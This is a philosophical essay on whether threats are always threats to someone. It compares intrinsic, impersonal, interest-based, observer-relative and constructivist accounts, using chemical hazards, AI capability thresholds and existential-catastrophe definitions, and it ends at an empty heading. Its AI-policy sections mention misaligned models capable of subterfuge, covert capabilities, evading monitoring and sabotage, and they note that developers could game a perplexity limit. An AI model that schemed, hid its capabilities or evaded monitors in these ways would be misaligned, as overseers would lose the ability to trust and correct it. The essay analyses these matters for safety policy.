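# Is a threat always a threat to someone? Relational and absolute accounts of threat, and what they imply for AI risk

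## What it means to call something a threat

A threat is something that could bring about a harm or a loss. People apply the word to floods, viruses, hostile armies, failing banks and, lately, very capable artificial intelligence, usually without saying who or what is threatened. Someone who calls a dam a threat may not mention the village below it, and someone who warns of losing "everything that matters" may not say to whom it matters. Philosophers and risk researchers disagree about whether these omissions are just shorthand. On relational accounts they are, because every threat is a threat to somebody or something, even when the speaker doesn't say so. On absolute accounts, a thing can be a threat without being a threat to anyone or anything. The choice between these accounts affects how people rank dangers, since they have to decide whose losses count and whether a loss can count when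 it is nobody's.

### Threats, hazards, dangers and risks

The word "threat" can mean a speech act or a standing danger. A gangster who tells a shopkeeper to pay up or lose the shop makes a threat in the first sense, with a speaker, a hearer and a condition. Philosophers who study such acts want to know how they differ from offers. In *A Libertarian Theory of Threat*, Dominiak and Wysocki (2016) reject the common answer, which depends on whether the hearer's well-being would fall or rise, and argue that the difference lies in the violation of property rights. That debate does not apply to an asteroid on course for the Earth, which is a threat in the second sense. A gangster who is bluffing can make a threat without posing a danger, and an arsonist can pose a danger without saying a word. The dispute between relational and absolute accounts is about standing dangers.

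Professionals do not agree on the word either. IADC's *Threat*, an entry in the lexicon of a drilling contractors' trade association, lists ten official and industry definitions. The US Department of Homeland Security counts anything with the potential to harm life, property or the environment, including natural events. The Canadian Standards Association requires an adversary with both the intention and the capability to do damage, so an earthquake doesn't qualify. The broad sense is more useful for philosophy because many of the dangers philosophers argue about involve no adversary. Several of the definitions mention damage to an "asset", which implies a relation, since a thing is an asset only to someone who has a use for it.

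"Threat", "hazard" and "risk" have different meanings. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A drum of solvent in an empty desert is a hazard but puts nobody at risk. Safety engineers rely on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a factory that uses flammable materials. Engineers can remove the hazard by switching to materials that don't burn, or leave it in place and reduce the risk by installing extinguishers and keeping sparks away. They prefer to remove the hazard when they can, because as long as the materials are there, an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire.

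Danger is harm close at hand. Mace and O'Sullivan, in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, imagine a traveller fording a river who sees a crocodile coming. She is in danger, and she needs no finer concept to know that she should get out. Now suppose she must choose between a distant ford upstream and a nearer one that meltwater may have flooded. At worst, she will have to turn back, so she is in no danger. But she does face a risk, and she has to weigh how likely the flood is against the longer walk upstream.

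Risk, then, is the possibility of a harm, though the word has a habit of escaping its definitions. Mace and O'Sullivan quote the risk analyst Stan Kaplan, who recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" soon after its founding; the committee worked for four years and then recommended that each author define the word for himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five uses that are common across disciplines. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of one (smoking is a risk), or its probability. It can mean a decision made with known probabilities. And it can mean an expected loss:

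risk = probability × severity

If risk is probability multiplied by the number of deaths, an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 200 people has a risk of 0.2 deaths. This formula entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many fields. A threat, in the sense of a standing danger, is closest to the cause of an unwanted event.

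### The places in a threat statement

To spell out the claim that something is a threat, a speaker may need to say what threatens, whom it could harm, which of that person's interests is at stake, and in what circumstances. *An Ontological Analysis of Risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, by Donato and Barton, gives the example of Paul walking under an unstable ceiling. (An ontology here is a formal vocabulary for the kinds of things a database describes.) The ceiling is what threatens, Paul is the person who could be harmed, and his bodily health is the interest at stake. The interest has to be specified separately because the same ceiling can endanger Paul in more than one way. If he also cares about his clothes, Donato and Barton count a second risk. The circumstances matter because when Paul leaves the room, the ceiling is as unstable as before but no longer puts him at risk.

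*The Common Ontology of Value and Risk* (Sales, Baião and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier theory, by Boholm and Corvellec, in which risk involves a source of risk, a thing at risk and a relationship connecting them. The paper adds goals and context. For example, a car parked on a city street has a different risk of theft than it would in a private garage, even though the car itself is the same.

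The last place, which causes most of the difficulty, is the standard of good and bad by which the outcome counts as a harm. The standard might be Paul's, a community's, or that of whoever is describing the scene, or the outcome might simply be bad, regardless of anyone's standard. In everyday talk, people seldom ask whose standard applies, because nearly everyone agrees that a ceiling falling on someone's head is bad. The five main accounts of threat differ on this question and on how many of the other places a threat really has.

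| Account | What a threat is | Places it keeps | Places it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | A property of the dangerous thing itself | What threatens, and the conditions that would set it off | Affected party, interest, standard |
| Impersonal | A possible loss of value, bad from no particular standpoint | What threatens, what would be lost, circumstances | Affected party, and anyone's personal standard |
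| Interest | A relation between a thing and the interests of an affected party | What threatens, affected party, interest, circumstances | The judge's standard |
| Observer-relative | Something bad by the values of the person judging | What threatens, circumstances, the judge's standard | Affected party and interest, unless the judge cares about them |
| Constructivist | A product of a community's practices and declarations | All five, with the community settling what fills them | None, though the individual's standard gives way to the shared one |

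On the impersonal account, something can be a threat without being a threat to anyone. Defenders of this account accept that most disasters have victims, but they deny that a loss must have a victim to be bad.

### The oxygen example

The relational and absolute accounts diverge over the buildup of free oxygen in the atmosphere, which began about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, gave off the gas as waste. Much of the life around them was anaerobic (it lived without oxygen), and the gas was poisonous to many of these microbes. Inside a cell, oxygen forms compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and a microbe without the enzymes to clear them away stops growing or dies. It is hard to say how many died, because microbes leave few fossils, but anaerobes today live mostly in places such as deep mud and the guts of animals. But a cell gets more than ten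 times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by fermenting it. Large, active animals, which appeared more than a billion years later, could not live without oxygen.

Most of the places are easy to fill. Oxygen was the threat, the affected parties were anaerobes without defences, and the interest at stake was their survival. Circumstances also mattered, since a microbe buried deep in sediment was in little danger from gas that never reached it. But the place for a standard is empty, because nobody was there to judge.

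On the intrinsic account, the threat lay in oxygen's chemical reactivity, which is also the property that made it so useful to animals. On the impersonal account, whether oxygen was a threat depends on how the Earth's history with it compares in value to a history without it. Anyone who thinks animal life adds a great deal of value will probably conclude that oxygen was no threat, and that the real danger would have been its failure to appear. On the interest account, oxygen both threatened the anaerobes and benefited the organisms able to use it.

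That last answer assumes that a microbe has interests that can be damaged. Donato and Barton face the same difficulty with a burning plant. They ground risk in an agent's aversion to some outcome. Fire is plainly bad given the plant's goal of staying alive, but it is doubtful that a plant is averse to anything. So they treat aversion as sufficient for risk and leave open whether it is necessary.

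On the observer-relative account, whether the rise of oxygen was a threat depends on who is judging. A biologist who is glad that animals exist and another who grieves for the lost microbial world could give opposite answers without either being mistaken. On the constructivist account, it was not a threat until some community came to treat it as one. Scientists' own language is divided, with some calling it the Great Oxidation Event and others the Oxygen Catastrophe.

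### Relational does not mean observer-dependent

Chocolate is poisonous to dogs because they break down one of its ingredients very slowly. "Poisonous" is a relational word. A substance is poisonous to some creature, at some dose, and a claim that leaves out the creature is incomplete. But once the claim specifies dogs, its truth doesn't depend on who is speaking or how they feel about dogs.

"Disgusting" seems to work differently. If Anna calls a cheese disgusting and Ben has a second helping, it is not obvious that either has got a fact wrong. It is a fact that the cheese disgusts Anna, and this is true for Ben as well. *Gastronomic Realism*, a paper on taste and value, treats a person's dislike of green peppers as an ordinary psychological fact. Whether something is poisonous to dogs plainly doesn't depend on the standard of the person using the phrase, but it is an open question whether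 the truth of "disgusting" on its own does.

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) defends moral properties that are "objective, though relational", starting from what is good for a particular person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Clear liquids would help him, as they help Tad, another traveller in the same state. What is good for Lonnie is relational because it depends on his body and situation. It is also objective, since Lonnie is wrong about it and a bystander who agreed with him would be wrong too.

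Writers on risk often miss the difference between depending on who is affected and depending on who is judging. Sales and colleagues argue that nothing is intrinsically at risk, because risk depends on goals, and then liken risk to beauty, which is in the eye of the beholder. In their example, a wallet dropped in the street is at risk of theft for its owner, but from an alert thief's perspective it is not at risk and presents an opportunity. Yet the thief can see that the owner may lose her wallet, which is why it is an opportunity for him. Owner and thief can agree on every fact, including that the theft would be bad for her and good for him. The two descriptions differ in which affected party they consider, so the example does not show that the truth about the risk depends on who is looking.

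Fumagalli, Engelberg and colleagues, in *On the Semantics of Risk Propagation*, build on the same theory and make the same shift. They say one observer may see a robbery as a risk and another may see it as an opportunity, but their observers are the victim and the robber, who both have a stake in the outcome. A better test would use two bystanders who have nothing to gain or lose and who agree about what the robbery would do to everyone involved. If they could still disagree about whether it was a threat, with neither of them mistaken, then whether it was a threat would depend partly on the observer's values.

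The affected party and the observer are easy to confuse because they are so often the same person, as when someone says "this threatens me." Donato and Barton's example of an unstable ceiling above Paul helps to separate them. For Paul's enemy Vladimir, who would like to see him crushed, the ceiling is an opportunity, but Vladimir can still say that it threatens Paul.

A threat may even depend on somebody's mind without depending on an observer's. For Donato and Barton, the risk to Paul exists because he is averse to injury, and it would vanish if he stopped caring. He doesn't have to know about the risk. He is at risk even if he has never looked up, or is asleep or in a coma, because his aversion is a standing disposition. So the risk depends on Paul's attitudes and nobody else's. Lonnie's case is a reason to doubt that it should depend even on Paul's. Sales and colleagues argue that not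 even death is bad absolutely, citing a suicide attacker whose death serves his own goals. The example shows that the attacker accepts dying, but it doesn't settle whether dying is bad for him, just as Lonnie's craving for milk doesn't settle whether milk is good for Lonnie.

### Evidence and values

Observers also matter in a more ordinary way, because they have different evidence and so assign different probabilities. This causes a good deal of confusion. Mace and O'Sullivan adapt a case about two neighbours in Western Australia, each about to drill into the wall of a house from the 1970s. The neighbours have the same evidence about asbestos, but only one wall contains it. On the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's "modal" account, risk depends on how little the world would have to change for the bad event to happen, so the neighbour with asbestos runs the greater risk, whatever anyone knows.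 Mace and O'Sullivan find this hard to accept and think the two neighbours run the same risk. On views that tie risk to a body of evidence, a surveyor who tests the walls would rightly estimate the risks differently from the owners.

Ordinary usage supports both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the snake has no poison. Whichever view is right, nobody in these cases disagrees about values. Everyone thinks that asbestos in the lungs is bad, and better evidence would make their estimates of the risk converge.

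Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, and either can depend on an observer. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, neither does in the standard models of technological risk, because they take probabilities to be real frequencies or propensities and measure utility by an objective quantity, such as the number of deaths. The probability depends on the observer's evidence if an analyst uses a degree of belief instead of a frequency, and the severity depends on the observer's values if the analyst judges how bad the deaths are instead of counting them. The phrase "subjective risk" has covered both. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that psychologists in the 1970s often used it to mean a person's estimate of the objective risk, while later researchers found that people's appraisals also reflect concerns such as control and tampering with nature.

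Relational and absolute accounts of threat differ over values. Two people with the same evidence about oxygen, or about a robbery, may still disagree about whether it is a threat, and further measurement may not settle the disagreement. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, concludes that risk is both fact-laden and value-laden, rejecting the view that physical facts alone determine it and the view that it is a social construction independent of those facts. This leaves open whether the values belong to the people who might be harmed, to whoever is making the judgment, or, on some accounts, to no one in particular.

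## Threat as a property of the dangerous thing itself

Petrol gives off enough vapour to catch fire at about −40 °C. Chemists find this temperature, called the flash point, by slowly warming a sample in a cup, passing a small flame over it and noting when the vapour first ignites. Petrol has a flash point whether or not anyone is near it. A laboratory can measure it before the fuel goes on sale, and an arsonist and a fire inspector would get the same result.

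On the intrinsic account, a threat is a capacity of this kind, which belongs to the dangerous thing and stays with it wherever it goes. Regulators have good reason to like this account because they must act before anyone is hurt, and often can't know who will buy a chemical or where the buyer will keep it. People who disagree about whose losses matter can also agree about what a thing can do.

Philosophers call such capacities dispositions, meaning properties that show only in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if it stays in its box and nobody ever drops it. If threats are like fragility, they can exist for years without harming anyone, and a careful investigator can find them before they do.

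### Bacon and cigarettes

Chemical safety is based on this idea. In 2004 the International Programme on Chemical Safety, run jointly by three United Nations bodies, defined a hazard as an "inherent property" of an agent or situation that can cause adverse effects in an organism, system or population exposed to it. The UN's Globally Harmonized System, on which many countries base their warning labels, also classifies chemicals by their intrinsic properties. A liquid with a flash point below 23 °C falls into one of the two most severe categories for flammability, however much of it the buyer has. Quantity and exposure are considered later, when someone decides how to store it.

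The World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), also classifies hazards. Its groups grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. In October 2015, 22 experts reviewed more than 800 studies and put processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which already included tobacco. This confused many people, and some newspapers wrongly took it to mean that bacon was about as dangerous as smoking.

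The two risks differ greatly in size. The experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat every day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%, which would take a lifetime risk of 4% to about 4.7%. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Estimates the WHO cited at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

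IARC set out to identify things that can cause cancer, and it was right to include processed meat, because the evidence is strong. But a shopper wondering whether to give up bacon or cigarettes needs to know the dose and the size of the effect, and she can't learn either from the label they share. A defender of the intrinsic account can answer that capacities come in different strengths, and that tobacco smoke has a much stronger capacity to cause cancer. That is a fair answer, though it means that ranking threats by importance takes more than a list of hazards.

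### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies have borrowed the method. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to have stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind introduced "critical capability levels" in 2024, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 distinguished "High" from "Critical" capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy attached safeguards to each of several capability levels and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. The safeguards depended on what a model could do, whether or not anyone had yet misused it.

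Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

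Another threshold covers automating research, for now AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if AI normally improved ninefold in a year, it would have to improve 81-fold instead.

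The remaining threshold is for misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Anthropic heads this column of its table "capability or usage threshold", and the words "or usage" are important for the intrinsic account.

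AI has also turned out to be harder to test in advance than petrol. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November the company decided that it had met the current version of the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

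Zinner sees no contradiction, because one document was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading. That seems right, but it is awkward for the intrinsic account. If a company can cross a threshold because of models it has not yet built, the threshold does not measure a property of the models it has.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits for their models, based partly on how well the models predict text. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques harness the intelligence this process creates, so we should track the growth of AI's abilities by measuring how well models predict.

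The measure is called perplexity. Suppose a text has N tokens, and let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss", and a lower loss means better prediction.

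The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models showed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further abilities of this kind at around 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to go below an agreed log-perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date.

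This test is about as close as AI policy has come to a measure like a liquid's flash point. It requires a model and a text, but no information about weapons, users or victims. People with very different values could agree on the result, at least if they used the same text. But OpenAI's figures currently come from its own internal code, and other developers test on other data.

According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about and does not capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. Those gains have been large. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

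Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models are rewarded for succeeding at tasks. He also compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a broad index of capabilities, as reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

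| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a company could surely build. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single "zebra" in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it isn't clear whether some changes to training would count as tricks. Larsen and his colleagues would still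 welcome a perplexity limit, ideally alongside other measures.

Kaplan's preferred alternatives include broad tests of finished models and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He also wants developers to track how much AI speeds up their research, admit resident outside auditors, and wait a while before using a new model to build its successor. Much of this list concerns how laboratories behave. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance measures.

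None of this refutes the intrinsic account, since a better test of ability would still be a test of the model. But perplexity is precise and needs no view about harm, and for the same reason it gives little idea of what to fear. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Choosing what to test

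Many disinfectants kill both bacteria and fish. Manufacturers advertise the first effect and warn about the second. The disinfectant is equally destructive in both cases, so its chemistry doesn't explain why one effect is a selling point and the other a hazard.

The main objection to the intrinsic account generalises from cases like this:

1. Everything has countless capacities. A language model can write sonnets, correct someone's Welsh and perhaps help to make a nerve agent.
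2. Testers who look for threats pick out the capacities that could lead to harm.
3. Whether an effect is a harm depends on what it does to whoever undergoes it, and the capacity alone does not settle that.
4. So the intrinsic account can describe a capacity without mentioning an affected party, but it cannot explain what makes the capacity a threat.

Official definitions support this. The International Programme on Chemical Safety's definition begins with an inherent property and ends with an exposed organism, system or population. IARC's Group 1 covers things that are carcinogenic *to humans*. Each of Anthropic's thresholds exists because of a catastrophe that people would suffer. This also fits Hansson's view that risk is both fact-laden and value-laden. Chemists can measure what a dose does to fish, but it counts as a risk only if someone cares about the fish. Even the ability to seize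 power, which might endanger almost any goal, is a danger only to those who have goals.

Even a poison's toxicity depends on what is exposed to it. Relative to body weight, the dose of dioxin that kills a hamster is roughly a thousand times the dose that kills a guinea pig, so we have to specify the species when we state how toxic dioxin is.

Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons is also comparative. It depends on whether a team with the model could do what would otherwise require a rare specialist, where "otherwise" means in a world with no AI better than the best models of 2023. If the baseline were a world in which every laboratory already had such help, the same model might add nothing and fall below the threshold.

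### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick challenged the assumption that a thing's capacities lie wholly within it. A defender might hold this assumption even while granting that concern for people guides the choice of tests. McKitrick calls a disposition extrinsic if two perfect duplicates, under the same laws of nature, could differ in whether they have it. For example, a key has the power to open a particular front door, but it loses that power if the owner changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed.

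Vulnerability is another of her examples. A sleeping soldier becomes vulnerable when the sentry wanders off, although nothing about the soldier himself has changed. If vulnerability depends on surroundings, threats probably do too, since whatever makes the soldier more vulnerable to an enemy makes the enemy more of a threat to him.

Several philosophers, including David Lewis, have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) defends this view against McKitrick, partly by appealing to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. This is plausible for a lump of arsenic, which could still poison a person if there were one. It is harder to believe of the key, because that world would have no front door for it to open. A defender of the view can say that the key keeps a more general power to open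 any lock of a certain shape, and that changing the lock only removes an opportunity to use it. The defender can also say that the soldier could always have been hurt if attacked while unguarded, and that the sentry's absence only leaves the soldier unguarded.

This reply keeps the disposition intrinsic, but it makes much of what people care about depend on the circumstances. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis notes, following C. B. Martin, that dispositions can come in pairs, with two things each disposed to respond to the other and both contributing to the result. For example, chocolate's chemistry and a dog's metabolism may each be intrinsic, but poisoning requires both, and the threat to the dog is a fact about the pair.

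AI allows an unusually literal version of McKitrick's test, because engineers can copy a model exactly. Suppose they put one copy on an isolated computer and let another work throughout their company, with access to the company's code and a role in training the model's successor. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings could apply to the working copy and not to the isolated one, because it depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. If the threshold tracks a threat, that threat is not intrinsic to the model. A defender of the intrinsic view can reply that both copies are equally threatening and only the risk differs, but then "threat" just means "hazard".

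### Capability as a proxy

The objection shows that threats involve an affected party, but it doesn't show that they are a matter of opinion. Veterinarians can measure how much chocolate harms a dog of a given weight. IARC's figure of 18% describes a relation between meat and human beings, and it is still factual. Testers can measure how much a model helps would-be weapon-makers by giving comparable tasks to novices with and without it. The arsonist and the fire inspector can agree on the flash point, and also that the petrol would burn down a particular house and that the family inside would suffer. So the interest account also allows for agreement between people with different values, which had looked like a special advantage of the intrinsic account.

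Capability is also a useful proxy for threat, because it limits what can go wrong. A model that cannot help design a pathogen under any conditions will not help a terrorist or a careless student do so. Circumstances give weaker protection, since a company can widen a model's access in minutes and a thief who copies the model avoids most of the company's safeguards. Safety engineers prefer non-flammable materials to fire extinguishers for much the same reason.

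The proxy works best while models are weak. Anthropic's policy says that a developer's argument that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage may at first be simple and rely heavily on what the systems cannot do. Once that is no longer enough, the argument will need evidence about the models' tendencies, along with monitoring and restrictions on their use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already makes this second kind of argument. Of the eight claims behind its assessment of misalignment, one is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the others concern whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

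The intrinsic account is therefore right about hazards but incomplete as an account of threats. A regulator who knows only what a substance or a model can do usually has useful information, often early enough to act on it. But the same information would also help someone who wanted the harm to happen. A defender of the intrinsic account who calls something a threat without mentioning anyone it could hurt must find another way to explain why the outcome would be bad, and testing what the thing can do cannot provide that explanation.

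## Threat as the loss of value that counts from no one's standpoint

The impersonal account rests on the idea that some states of the world are better than others, whether or not they are better for anyone. Two arguments in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) support this account, though they concern goodness rather than threats.

### The world nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick, an older Cambridge philosopher, had written that nobody would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever see it. Moore disagreed. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds, one with everything they most admired in nature, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, and the other a single heap of filth. Nobody lives in either world or ever could, so no one will enjoy the beauty of the first or be offended by the filth of the second. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist.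 He added that people would have a duty to bring it about if they could do nothing more valuable with their efforts.

Suppose an asteroid is heading for the beautiful world. If Moore is right, it is a threat even though there is nobody for it to hurt. On the interest account it is not a threat, because no one's interests are at stake.

Moore admitted that he could not prove any of this. He was relying on intuition, and Sidgwick, on calm reflection, had the opposite intuition that beauty and knowledge were worth pursuing only as far as they made sentient beings happier. Also, anyone who pictures Moore's two worlds is looking at them in the mind's eye, and may prefer the first because it is nicer to look at.

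Moore's own definition of beauty also involves a spectator. Regan (2003) writes in *How to Be a Moorean* that Moore called a thing beautiful if admiring contemplation of it is good in itself. Regan likes this definition partly because it makes the spectator indispensable to realising the value of beauty. But if the spectator is indispensable, it is harder to see why a world without spectators should be worth having.

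The impersonal account does not depend on the beautiful world having value. Someone could believe that only pleasure is good, and so that both of Moore's worlds are worthless, but still think that pleasure is good from no one's standpoint in particular, so that the universe is better for containing some, whoever has it. Moore's other argument supports this version of the account.

### "My own good"

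People often talk as if something could be good for one person without being good in general. For example, a woman might call the pleasure of a hot bath "my own good". Moore thought this way of talking was confused.

1. The pleasure is hers, and so is the having of it.
2. The goodness of the pleasure is not hers, because goodness is not something that one person can own.
3. So if she is right to call it good, she can only mean that it is good absolutely that she should have this pleasure.
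4. But then everyone else has as much reason as she does to want her to have it.

Moore was attacking egoism, the doctrine that each person should ultimately pursue only their own happiness. He thought an egoist had to believe that each person's happiness was the only good thing, which is a contradiction if there is more than one person.

The argument also applies to threats. In Donato and Barton's example, an unstable ceiling hangs over Paul, and we would say that its collapse would be bad for him. On Moore's view, this can only mean that something bad would happen, and that it would happen in Paul's life. The fact that the loss would occur in his life doesn't explain why it is a loss.

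The second and third steps are both contested. "Good for" may not imply ownership, just as chocolate is poisonous to dogs without the poisonousness belonging to them. The third step depends on what "good" means. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, shares Moore's belief that simple goodness is the basic notion, but notes that Moore's reasoning works only if goodness cannot be analysed in other terms. Sidgwick analysed it as, roughly, what a person ought to desire. On that analysis, it is consistent to say that the woman ought to desire her own pleasure while her neighbour ought to desire his.

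*The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended* presents a modern version of Moore's reading of "good for", in which what is good for someone is, roughly, whatever is simply good and located in that person's life. Critics object that this makes too many things good for people. On this view, if it is simply good that a murderer goes to prison, then prison is good for the murderer, since the punishment happens in his life. Hurka suggests that a defender could add a condition, for example that the person must want or enjoy the thing.

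### What makes a catastrophe existential

Impersonal value matters a great deal to people who study human extinction, because most of the loss they worry about would have no victim. If humanity died out next year, the people who would have been born later would never exist, so nobody could deprive them of anything. Researchers call events on this scale existential catastrophes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines several definitions of the term to find one that fits the cases researchers fear.

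The obvious definition of existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of the human species. It has to be premature because our species will end eventually, if only when the universe runs down. But Greaves sees no reason to care about species as such. If our descendants evolved until biologists had to give them a new name, nothing would have gone wrong. Similarly, she thinks replacement by another kind of being, whether genetically enhanced "posthumans", AI systems or a mutant competitor, need not be a catastrophe when considered impartially, as long as the newcomers have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even replacement by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe, if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. The debate over AI successors is largely about whether to accept this conclusion. The conclusion fits the impersonal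 account, because if value counts from no one's standpoint, the human standpoint has no special claim.

Greaves's improved version is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. It still leaves out disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war could leave a small population living at subsistence level for the rest of human history, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to rule the world permanently. Either might be about as bad as extinction.

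Her next candidate is an event that causes the loss of much of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The loss need not occur during the event. We count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of the tsunami, but most of the loss from extinction would come long afterwards.

The trouble with this definition is that people can apply it with certainty only in hindsight. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. The small delay this causes affects which people are later born, and a century later leads to a permanent dictatorship. Under this definition, helping that person was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, but she doesn't think it would lead anyone to make bad decisions.

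She therefore turns to expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable they are. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of how things turn out, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. The left side is the value we should expect to lose if C happened, and the bracketed term on the right is the value we should expect to lose from extinction.

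Greaves uses "if C" to ask what C would cause, not what people could infer from learning that C had happened. To see why, suppose a dictatorship has taken over the world and nobody can ever dislodge it, but only its inner circle knows this. When the public finds out, everyone's hopes collapse, but the discovery has made nothing worse.

Her definition uses the probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports, so two evaluators with different evidence may disagree about whether C qualifies. The definition is relative to an observer only in this sense, just as a surveyor and a homeowner with different evidence can disagree about the risk of asbestos. The value of each possible future does not depend on who is judging.

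Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by lost potential. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys potential and Ord uses "humanity" in an equally broad sense.

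It is less clear what "potential" means. If it means the best future that is still possible, it hardly ever shrinks. Greaves's example is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so humanity has lost no potential. Expected value gives a different answer. Suppose that, on a scale where extinction is worth 0, humanity's future was worth 100 before the takeover. It would be worth 100 again after a successful revolt, but only 5 if the regime survives. Its expected value is now

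0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold α is 50% or 90%.

"Potential" could also mean how well we should expect things to go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this because people fear permanent dictatorship precisely as a case in which humanity would not act well. She concludes that potential should be understood as expected value, and she settles on the permanent loss of a large fraction of it. "Permanent" excludes a freak case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century before life returns to normal.

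### Definitions and disagreement

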